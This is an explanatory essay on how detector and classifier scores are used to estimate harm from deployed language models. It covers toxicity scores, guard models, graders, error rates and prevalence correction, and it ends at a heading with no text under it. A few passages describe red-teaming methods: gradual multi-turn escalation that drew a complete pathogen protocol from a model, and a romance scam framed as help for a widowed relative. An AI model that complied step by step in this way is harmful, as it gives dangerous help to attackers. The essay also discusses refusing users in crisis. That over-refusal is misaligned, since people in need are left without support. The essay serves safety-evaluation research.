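# Classifier and Detector Outputs as Measures of Harm from Deployed Language Models

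## What it means to measure harm with a detector

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to what a person types. The big commercial models have hundreds of millions of users, and a small part of what they write causes or could cause harm. Examples include abuse aimed at the reader, working instructions for a weapon, and encouragement to someone who is thinking about suicide. No company has enough staff to read every reply, so developers and outside researchers use a second program, a *detector*, to give each reply a score or label for harm, and then count or average the results. The detector may be a small classifier trained on comments people had marked as rude, a *guard model* (a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe under a written policy), or a *grader* (a general-purpose language model with a scoring rubric in its prompt).

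How well a count of flagged conversations measures harm depends on how the detector errs and which conversations it was run on. The count is easy to produce and looks like a measurement of harm, but neither of these factors can be determined from the count alone.

### The harm function and its average

Write $x$ for a prompt, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it replies, and $y$ for the reply. A *harm function* $h$ is a rule that gives each such pair a number $h(x, y)$, usually from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as the scale goes). *Expected harm* is the average of that number over the interactions a deployed model actually has:

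$$\mathbb{E}[h(X, Y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i)$$

On the left, $X$ and $Y$ are a prompt and its reply, picked at random from real use. The right-hand side is the average score over $n$ interactions, which can be computed. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses older statistical names for the same two layers. It calls the score of a single output a *loss* and any summary of losses over a population a *risk*. The simplest risk is the plain average. The loss doesn't require a correct answer to compare the output with, so a detector can supply it.

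The prompt has to go into $h$ because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has launched experiments with a bug in them and adds that they should all be killed, which reads as a call for murder if the mention of the experiments is left out.

If $h$ only takes the values 0 and 1, expected harm is the share of interactions that are harmful. With a graded scale, it is ambiguous. An expected harm of 0.001 may mean that one reply in a thousand is as bad as the scale allows, or that every reply is very faintly unpleasant, and most people would want to know which. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, make roughly this objection to the average. They argue that nearly all outputs are normal, so the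 rare terrible one barely changes the mean. They prefer to average over only the worst part of the distribution, a measure called conditional value at risk. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for scoring social harm, also puts worst cases ahead of the average. The objection is fair, but a tail average still requires an $h$, and it depends more on individual scores being right because it is calculated from only a handful of interactions.

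A more basic limit is that $h$ scores one interaction at a time. Rauh and colleagues distinguish *instance harm*, such as a slur, from *distributional harm*, which exists only in aggregate. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody by itself, but a model might cause harm if nearly all the doctors it writes about are men. Averaging the scores of single replies cannot detect that pattern.

### What developers want the number for

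The obvious use of detector scores is to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, compares Astra's scores with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test prompts.

A developer can also set a limit on the number as a condition of release. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that will launch a chatbot only with 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will score under 0.05 for toxicity. It tests 25 candidate prompts on a sample of user queries and keeps only those that meet the limit. The statistics are sound, but the limit applies to a toxicity score, and if a score of 0.05 corresponds to nothing in particular, the guarantee is of little use even when it holds.

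Developers also use detectors to watch for change. OpenAI writes that it continues to monitor the same categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasting rates of bad behaviour and then checking the forecasts against real traffic. These comparisons require a measure that stays consistent. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

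In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a bad event is with how severe it would be. Most published harm scores measure only likelihood. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a scoring rule. It found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which count a mild insult and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

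### One reply, measured three ways

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to open a padlock without its key. The chatbot explains in general terms how cheap padlocks work and why some give way easily. A detector for instructions that assist crime scores the reply 0.62. The system flags any interaction that scores above a *threshold*, which the developer has set at 0.5, so the reply counts as 1 in the monthly total. Later, a human reviewer reads the exchange, finds the advice vague and widely known, and rates its severity 0.2. Meanwhile, the man has found his key, nobody acts on the reply, and no damage follows.

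*Directly measured harm* is the value the detector assigns without human involvement, here 0.62, or 1 after the threshold is applied. *Audited harm* is the value after reviewers have examined the interaction, here 0.2. *Realised harm* is the damage to people or property that followed, here 0. A thousand replies with this history would have an average harm of 1, 0.62, 0.2 or 0, depending on which measure someone reported.

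A detector's score and a human reviewer's rating measure different things. At best, the score expresses how likely it is that a reply breaks a rule, while the rating expresses how bad the reply is. Often the score can't even be read as a probability. Chen and colleagues note that a toxicity score of 0.85 might mark a sentence as very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study, and that machine scores can fail to rank outputs in the order human raters would. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to outcomes. Applying a threshold doesn't fix these problems, and it discards the differences between scores on the same side of it, so that with a cutoff of 0.5, for example, 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

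Detectors can also score harmful replies too low. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a reply can be polite and free of profanity and still contain detailed instructions for something illegal. A detector that relies on tone might give such a reply 0.1, a reviewer might give it 0.9, and someone might use it to commit a burglary. Putting the resulting harm on the same scale is a further problem, because someone has to decide how to convert a broken door or a stay in hospital into a number from 0 to 1.

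Audited harm is also an imperfect measure, because reviewers disagree with each other and the same reviewer may not give the same rating twice. For this reason, Chen and colleagues model the human rating as random, even though they treat it as the ground truth. In one of their examples, a public collection of two million online comments, up to ten people rated each comment for toxicity, and the "true" score is the average of their ratings.

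### Counting a detector's mistakes

Take 1,000 interactions, and suppose careful reviewers find 20 of them harmful. The *prevalence* of harm, its true share under the reviewers' definition, is 2%. A detector with its threshold at 0.5 sorts the same interactions like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
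| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful interactions that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless interactions that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged interactions that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). This detector is passable, but reporting its flagged share as the harm rate would give 6.5% (65 of 1,000), more than three times the true rate of 2%. Harmless interactions are so common that the 49 flagged by mistake outnumber all 20 harmful ones.

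If we raise the threshold to 0.8, the detector might flag 10 harmful interactions and 10 harmless ones. Sensitivity would then fall to 50%, the false-positive rate would fall to about 1%, and precision would rise to 50%. The flagged share would be 2%, which matches the true rate only because the number of harmless interactions flagged happens to equal the number of harmful ones missed.

*Calibration* is a property of a detector's raw scores, before any threshold. A detector is calibrated if each score matches the fraction of interactions with that score that are harmful. For example, about 30 of every 100 interactions scored at 0.3 should be harmful, and about 90 of every 100 scored at 0.9. If only 10 of the 100 at 0.3 were harmful, that score would overstate the risk threefold. In a population where the detector is calibrated, the average raw score equals the prevalence of harm, so one could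 estimate prevalence without a threshold. This condition is demanding, and a detector that meets it on forum comments may not meet it on chatbot replies.

Sensitivity also depends on how clear-cut the cases are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades the severity of misbehaviour by coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) from 0 to 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 internal transcripts that its staff had labelled severity 3, and the monitor returned 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline cases of severity 3, the figure was 69%. The share of real cases that the monitor catches therefore depends on how many of them are borderline.

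### Which conversations go into the average

The same GPT-5.5 card contains two harassment figures. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on deliberately difficult test prompts, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models still got wrong, so about 18% of its replies failed. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, OpenAI took recent de-identified conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of its harassment policy, roughly 1/300 of the failure rate on the difficult prompts.

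Both can be true if difficult prompts are rare. If three in every 1,000 turns were as difficult as the test prompts, and the rest never went wrong, a failure rate of 17.8% on the difficult ones would come to about 0.053% overall. (OpenAI does not report the actual share; I chose three in 1,000 to match the two rates.) If the share of difficult prompts doubled, say because the product had reached a different group of users, expected harm would double with no change in the model. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about whole systems. Once they combine benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is, systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

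OpenAI writes in both the GPT-5.5 and the Astra card that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average production traffic. It uses such prompts because earlier, easier tests no longer distinguished one model from the next, and because some failures are too rare to find by sampling. OpenAI cannot expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Difficult prompts are the right tool for seeing how a model fails under pressure, but error rates on them do not estimate expected harm. The guarantees of Zollo and colleagues would not apply to these rates either, since in their basic form they require a sample from the same distribution that the model will meet in use.

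The 0.056% figure also warrants some caution. It is a direct measurement of harm, but all the labels are automatic. It describes the model without its other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower. OpenAI also calls the method experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant. The rate is per turn, so if bad turns occurred independently, a 20-turn conversation would have about a 1.1% chance of containing at least one. Bad turns probably cluster, in which case fewer conversations would be affected, but each would contain more bad turns on average.

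### From detector to reviewer, and from reviewer to the world

Even with perfect sampling, two gaps remain between a detector's average and harm in the world. Evidence that narrows one may not narrow the other.

The harm a detector measures can differ from the harm human reviewers find when they audit the replies. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate on the difficult prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which do not violate its policies, though the drop alone would suggest that the model had become more hateful. A company can narrow the gap between detector and reviewer by paying people to read more of the flagged replies and some of the unflagged ones.

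Reviewing more outputs does much less to narrow the gap between audited and realised harm, because the reviewer sees the text but not what the reader did next. Rauh and colleagues define harm as the real-world effect on people that an evaluation's metrics are meant to approximate, though the approximation is often loose. They observe that a benchmark can test whether a reply endorses a conspiracy theory, while the underlying worry is whether such theories undermine democracy. Yu and colleagues call this a proxy of a proxy: test prompts stand in for the danger, and a score stands in for how the model responded to the prompts.

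Agents act on files and accounts as well as writing text, so researchers can sometimes check for harm directly by inspecting what an agent changed. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia and Neekhra (2026) used the same grader and list of harms across three test environments and varied only what the grader could observe. In two of the environments, a grader that read the transcript of what the agent said and did found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a grader that could inspect the state of the environment raised this to 94%. In the third environment, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. A human reviewer with only the transcript would presumably miss some of the same harms. This method also depends on having a final state to inspect, which an ordinary chat does not leave.

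## Toxicity scores, policy classifiers and unsafe-instruction detectors as harm functions

A detector learns from texts that people have labelled, and its score predicts the label a new text would get. The score's meaning therefore depends on the question the labellers answered. For a toxicity model, they decided whether a comment was rude enough to drive people away. For a policy classifier, they decided whether a text broke a written rule. For dangerous instructions, some labellers judged what the user had asked for and others judged whether the reply would help. All of these detectors can give a number between 0 and 1, so it is easy to average their scores without noticing that the labellers answered different questions.

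### Toxicity models

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, launched the toxicity model Perspective in 2017 as a free web service. Perspective gives a piece of text a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. A score of 0.8 means about eight readers in ten would. Jigsaw trained the model on comments from sources such as the New York Times and Wikipedia, after asking people to mark a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

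A toxicity score estimates the share of readers who would call a text toxic, not how severe the harm is. Nearly everyone would call "you're an idiot" toxic, so it might score 0.95, while a calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote might divide readers and score 0.5 (both scores are invented). The average score of a model's replies estimates how often a reader would object to one of them. A model that insults a few users can therefore be rated more toxic than one that politely argues for taking away people's rights.

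Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model from Unitary, works in much the same way. Unitary trained it on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and it gives separate scores for toxicity, insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. The main practical difference is that anyone can download Detoxify and keep a copy.

In 2022, when many tests of language-model harm relied on Perspective, Rauh and colleagues compared its intended use with its use in those tests. Perspective was trained on comments people wrote in reply to an article or to each other, but it scores a comment without the surrounding thread. Text from a language model can also be much longer than a comment and on quite different subjects. An earlier analysis of DeepMind's Gopher had found that the books in its training data scored as more toxic on average than one would expect of news or Wikipedia text, which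 is closer to Perspective's training data. Books may really be ruder, or one strong word in a long passage may be enough to raise the score, and the average doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Rauh and colleagues also found that Perspective and many language-model tests consider harm to different people. Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns a reader who might leave the conversation, while many of the tests concern the people a text describes, who may never read it. A reader's reaction also depends on who seems to be speaking. People may accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it refers to, but it isn't clear that they would accept it from a chatbot that claims to be a member. Researchers could not adjust for any of this because Perspective's users cannot change its definition. Jigsaw's documentation listed automated moderation as a use to avoid.

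This was an argument about fit, with no estimate of the error in the published toxicity numbers. It also dates from when researchers mostly tested models that continued a piece of text. Most people now use chatbots trained to be polite, which if anything makes toxicity a weaker proxy for harm, because their dangerous replies are usually polite too.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. Once the service closes, researchers will be unable to use it to score new outputs or check old results. Any detector that exists only as a company's web service could be lost in the same way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons about measurement infrastructure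 from the closure.

### Policy classifiers and guard models

OpenAI's Moderation API is also a web service, but it is organised around a list of prohibited kinds of content. OpenAI trained its moderation models on text that people had labelled against written category definitions. The current service returns a separate score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, instructions for self-harm, and graphic violence, so the scores need not add up to 1. It also gives each category a yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI does not publish the thresholds that turn scores into flags.

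*Test-Time Safety Alignment* turns these scores into a harm function by taking the highest of them:

$$h(y) = \max_c s_c(y)$$

Here $s_c(y)$ is the score of reply $y$ in category $c$. The prompt $x$ doesn't appear because the method sends only the reply to the API, so the score can't reflect what the user asked. The paper stops its procedure when the top score is below 0.1, on the grounds that developers have found scores above 0.1 worth acting on. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem the natural choice, would count far fewer replies as harmful.

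A guard model is a language model that outputs its assessment in words. Llama Guard, a series from Meta, is the standard example. Its input contains a list of prohibited categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess the last message. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category's code. For the first version, in 2023, Meta's in-house testers labelled about 14,000 prompts and replies against such a list. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, covers 14 categories and can also assess images.

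To get a number out of this, one looks at the step just before the model writes its first word. At that point, the network has given every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Higher logits mean more probable words. If $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$ the logit for "safe", and we ignore all other words, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

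With logits of 2.0 and 0.6, for example, the probability is 0.80. It depends only on the difference between the two logits and is 0.5 when they are equal. A developer can therefore set a threshold at any value between 0 and 1 instead of accepting whichever word the model would have written.

The result is the probability that the guard model outputs a word such as "unsafe". It reflects how strongly the text resembles training examples that people labelled unsafe, regardless of their severity. Training on yes-or-no labels also tends to push guard models towards scores very close to 0 or 1, and it doesn't ensure that the scores are calibrated.

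Some policies have borderline cases that don't fit either "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whom one asks. Suppose the model gives a reply a probability of 0.35 for "safe", 0.45 for "controversial" and 0.20 for "unsafe". A strict developer who counts controversial content as a violation would put the probability of a violation at 0.65, while a lenient one would put it at 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, only the strict developer would flag the reply, even though both use the same detector output.

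### Detectors for dangerous instructions

A detector for dangerous instructions can judge either the request or the reply. Request detectors are useful for blocking because they can act before the model writes anything. But if a harm function $h$ depends only on the prompt, every model gets the same expected harm on the same set of prompts, even a model that refuses all of them. In live traffic, a request detector's average output measures how often people ask for dangerous things, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a new model is safer than the last one.

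Detectors that judge the reply check whether it gives the user what they wanted. HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, includes such a classifier. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on labels from GPT-4. The classifier receives a description of the harmful behaviour and the reply, then outputs yes or no depending on whether the reply is a clear and substantial example of that behaviour. Only discussing the topic doesn't count. Like other pass/fail labels, the output doesn't show how harmful the reply is.

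StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues also published in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a rubric. They were worried that researchers were counting attacks on chatbots as successes when the chatbot had agreed to help and then written something useless. A grader first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

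$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{c + s}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $c$ is how convincing the reply is and $s$ is how specific. A reply rated 5 for convincing and 3 for specific has $c = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, so it scores 0.75.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of language models, uses a longer rubric for questions about chemistry and biology. A grader (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) gives each reply up to 25 points each for completeness, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the necessary resources are, and how far it goes beyond public information. The paper calls the total out of 100 "severity".

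These rubrics come closer to measuring harm than a policy label does, because useless help is unlikely to hurt anyone. But they measure the quality of the help, not how much damage it could do. In StrongREJECT, perfect instructions for stealing a bicycle or for making a bomb would both score 1. The FUSE rubric has no item for how many people a result might injure. Most of its 200 questions are technical and could serve good or bad purposes, and 71 are in a chemical-safety category. A thorough answer to an ordinary laboratory question could presumably earn a high severity score.

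It is also hard to decide what counts as a refusal. Jin and colleagues search the first 500 characters of a reply for set refusal phrases, so a reply that opens with one counts as a refusal even if it then gives the instructions. Similarly, Anthropic cautions that a grader may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains the harmful information, according to Business Standard.

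### From scores to one harm number

Suppose two models answer the same five risky prompts. A guard model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a grader rates the severity of each reply that complies, out of 100. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Prompt | Model A: detector score | Model A: severity | Model B: detector score | Model B: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.95 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.20 | refused |
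| 3 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.15 | refused |
| 4 | 0.10 | refused | 0.10 | refused |
| 5 | 0.05 | refused | 0.10 | refused |

Model A often gives a little help with something it shouldn't. Model B nearly always refuses, but the one time it complies, its reply is very dangerous. The usual ways to summarise the results disagree about which model is worse:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
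| Flag rate, threshold 0.5 | 60% | 20% | A |
| Flag rate, threshold 0.8 | 0% | 20% | B |
| Mean detector score | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Highest detector score | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Compliance rate | 60% | 20% | A |
| Mean severity of compliant replies | 20 | 90 | B |
| Compliance rate × mean severity | 12 | 18 | B |

The flag rate is the most common choice and the easiest to explain, but moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reverses the ranking. The mean score needs no threshold, but it includes the small scores of refusals, which contribute 0.55 to Model B's total of 1.50. In a real test with thousands of harmless replies, scores of 0.02 or 0.03 could account for most of the average.

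A developer can also weight each flagged reply by severity. Suppose Model A produces three minor flagged replies, each with a weight of 1, and Model B produces one serious one. Model A is worse if the serious reply's weight is below 3, and the ranking reverses if it is above 3. The detector doesn't determine these weights, so someone has to choose them, and that choice can matter more than the choice of detector.

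At an earlier step, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reduces the several scores for one reply to a single score by taking the maximum over categories. This prevents low scores in the other 12 categories from masking a high score in one. However, the maximum is not the probability that the reply breaks at least one rule. If a reply had a 0.4 chance of breaking the harassment rule and an independent 0.4 chance of breaking the violence rule, the chance that it broke at least one would be 0.64, while the maximum is 0.4. Taking the maximum also treats equal scores as equally bad across categories, so 0.6 for sexual content outranks 0.5 for instructions for self-harm.

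Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, testers often draw several replies to each prompt. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* draws three and averages their results. A stricter rule counts the prompt as a failure if any of the replies is harmful. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is

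$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $k = 10$, this is about 18%. A model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt and one that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest both have a 2% failure rate on single replies. When each prompt is scored by the worst of ten replies, their failure rates are 18% and 2%. This stricter rule makes sense for an attacker who keeps retrying, but it overstates the harm to ordinary users, who mostly ask once. It also increases the effect of detector errors. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would fail nearly 10% of harmless prompts at ten replies each, if its errors were independent.

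The last rule in the table is the one Jin and colleagues use. They call the result expected harm and write it as

$$EH = (1 - RR) \cdot H_{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{compliant}} H_i$$

$RR$ is the share of the $N$ prompts that get no compliant reply, $H_i$ is the severity of reply $i$, and $H_{\text{cond}}$ is the mean severity among compliant replies. The right-hand side is an ordinary average in which every refusal counts as 0. For Model A, the three severities add up to 60, and dividing by five prompts gives 12, the same as 60% of 20.

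Splitting the average into two factors is useful because either factor alone is misleading. Mean severity covers only the replies in which a model complied, so a model that almost never complies can have the same value as one that almost always does. The product can also hide differences. Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models, and two had almost the same expected harm despite differing in both factors. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every question at a mean severity of 69.60, for an expected harm of 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with 89.5% of questions at a mean severity of 77.07, for an expected harm of 68.98.

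Severity varied little between the 12 models, from about 69 to 78, so the expected-harm ranking mostly followed how often each model declined to answer. Some models returned empty replies, probably because of a filter between the model and the user, and the ranking depended heavily on whether these counted as declining. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in words on only 1% of the questions and returned nothing on another 17%. Counting an empty reply as harmless gave it an expected harm of 63.93, the third lowest of the 12. When Jin and colleagues instead assumed that the missing replies would have been as severe as the visible ones, the figure rose to 77.18, the highest of the 12.

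Both calculations are reasonable, but they answer different questions. An empty reply shows the user of the filtered service no text, so a score of zero is fair for that service. A company that plans to run the model behind a different filter would care more about the higher figure, though it is a guess about replies nobody saw.

Jin and colleagues state that their unit is rubric points per question, not the probability of harm in the real world. It can be read as an average severity only if equal steps on the rubric are equally bad. They also found that their grader scored replies 18.4 points higher on average than human experts did, so they use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. The FUSE figures therefore support only comparisons between models on these questions, and for models with many empty replies, even those comparisons depend on how empty replies are counted.

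### What a score for one reply leaves out

All these rules treat a refusal as harmless, or nearly so. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes safety tests more broadly, as measuring whether a reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. A refusal can fail such a test, and Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when a user is in crisis. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on refusal rate while giving no support to the people who needed it.

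A detector whose lowest score is 0 can't measure how much harm a reply prevents. If one chatbot persuades a suicidal user to call a friend and another says that it can't discuss the subject, both replies might score 0.01. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. This identifies the chatbot that refuses too much, but it doesn't give the helpful one a better harm score.

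Scoring one reply at a time also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. Anthropic writes that people get harmful information out of models by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Jin and colleagues observed this in a separate part of FUSE, where an automated attacker held a five-round conversation with each model and chose each new message according to whether the model had just refused, partly complied or fully complied. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters but by the fifth round had supplied a complete operational protocol for work with a pathogen.

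In that example, a detector could have caught the harm by scoring the fifth reply. Other cases are harder because no single reply looks bad. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user plans a romance scam but gradually presents it as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Advice on writing a warm first message or judging whether someone is well off is harmless. Scored separately, five such replies might each get about 0.1, so their mean and maximum would also be about 0.1, below the threshold. Someone who read the whole conversation could see that the model was helping to target lonely people with money.

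Giving the detector more context helps with this. Llama Guard takes the earlier messages as input but labels only the last one. Anthropic recommends evaluating the complete conversation and failing the model if it replies inappropriately at any point. This works for the scam only if the grader judges each reply in light of the earlier messages. If a detector scored each reply in isolation, the highest of the five scores would still be about 0.1.

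Failing a conversation for any one bad reply applies the worst-of-several rule to turns. Longer conversations have more chances to fail, so a failure rate per conversation means little without the number of turns. Jin and colleagues fix the number within each subject, at five rounds for chemistry and biology and three for cybersecurity. They also score the whole conversation out of 100, which preserves some of the difference between a model that slips slightly at the end and one that complies with harmful requests throughout.

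Testing single replies instead of conversations can change which model looks safer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 commercial models ranked differently on the two kinds of test in a study by Cisco, which sells security products.

Paying people to play the user in thousands of these conversations is expensive. Anthropic instead has a second language model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. This is more realistic than a fixed script, because a real user would also change tactics after a refusal. But the failure rate then depends on the simulated user as well as the tested model. A more persistent or inventive simulated user will produce more failures from the same model. If the simulated user is always trying to cause harm, the failure rate does not estimate expected harm, just as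 the error rates on OpenAI's difficult prompts do not.

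## How detector errors carry over into estimated expected harm

A detector's false positives raise the estimate of expected harm, and its false negatives lower it. The size of the effect depends on the detector, but even more on how rare the harm is.

### The flag rate

Write $p$ for the prevalence of harm, $s$ for the detector's sensitivity and $f$ for its false-positive rate. The *flag rate* $q$, the share of all conversations that the detector flags, is

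$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

The first term is the harmful conversations it catches, and the second is the harmless ones it flags by mistake.

In a million conversations with a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 are harmful. A decent detector, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, flags 800 of these, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. The total of 10,790 flags gives a flag rate of 1.079%, about eleven times the true prevalence.

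Dividing the error by the prevalence separates the two kinds of mistake:

$$\frac{q - p}{p} = \frac{f}{p} - (1 - s + f)$$

Missed cases can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but the false-positive term $f/p$ has no upper limit and grows as harm gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured rate 90% too high, even with a sensitivity of 90%. They therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly to reduce false positives. They add that Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline posts, so the excess in the estimate still reflects content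 users would rather not see, though that content doesn't break the policy.

Misses and false alarms cancel at a prevalence of $f/(1 - s + f)$, which is 4.8% for the detector above. The flag rate overstates harm below that prevalence and understates it above. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports partial cancellation in a language-model judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

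A flag rate can still set an upper limit on the true rate $p$ when the false-positive rate $f$ is unknown. Since $f(1-p)$ is never negative, $p$ can be at most $q/s$. OpenAI's estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might be harassment came from automatic labels. A labeller that wrongly flagged about one in 1,800 harmless turns would produce that figure even if there were no harassment, so the figure is more useful for setting an upper limit than as an estimate. If the labeller caught 80% of real cases, the true rate could be at most 0.07%, leaving sampling error aside.

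Calculating the ceiling requires knowing the detector's sensitivity, which may be low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge with that sensitivity flagged 10% of turns, it would imply that between 29% and 56% were defective, depending on the error rates assumed. This range is only a rough illustration, because the sensitivity is per pattern while the flag rate is per turn. On one dataset, the judge flagged nothing, which could mean that there were no defects or that the judge couldn't recognise any of the kinds present.

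### Inverting the formula

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for prevalence:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders. For the detector above, subtracting the 1% false positive rate from the 1.079% flag rate and dividing by 0.79 gives the true prevalence of 0.1%.

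The subtraction removes nearly all of the flag rate, so the estimate depends on the remaining 0.079 percentage points. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can therefore be larger than the prevalence of harm. In every row below, the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the developer corrects the flag rate assuming a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Actual sensitivity | Actual false-positive rate | Flag rate | Corrected prevalence |
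|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.079% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 0.979% | −0.026% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 1.179% | 0.226% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.069% | 0.087% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate can make the estimate of expected harm negative or more than double it, while an error of 10 percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by only 13%.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to a film catalogue, using an error rate estimated from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. This avoids an impossible number, but the resulting zero can look like good news. If a developer set negative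 monthly estimates to zero and left overestimates unchanged, the yearly average would tend to be too high.

More labels would help, but reviewers would have to check about 240,000 harmless conversations to get the corrected prevalence within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, by the usual formula for the sampling error of a proportion. Dobi and colleagues find the same imbalance and concentrate their checking on harmless posts. But if reviewers had read 240,000 randomly chosen conversations, counting the harmful ones would give a more precise estimate than the correction. Statisticians have developed estimators that use smaller reviewed samples more efficiently.

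The correction also divides any error in the numerator by $s - f$, known as Youden's $J$. This is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often. The error grows by a factor of about 1.3 for the detector above and 10 for one with a $J$ of 0.1. At $J = 0$, the formula gives no estimate, because the flag rate is the same whatever the prevalence.

### How a ranking can reverse

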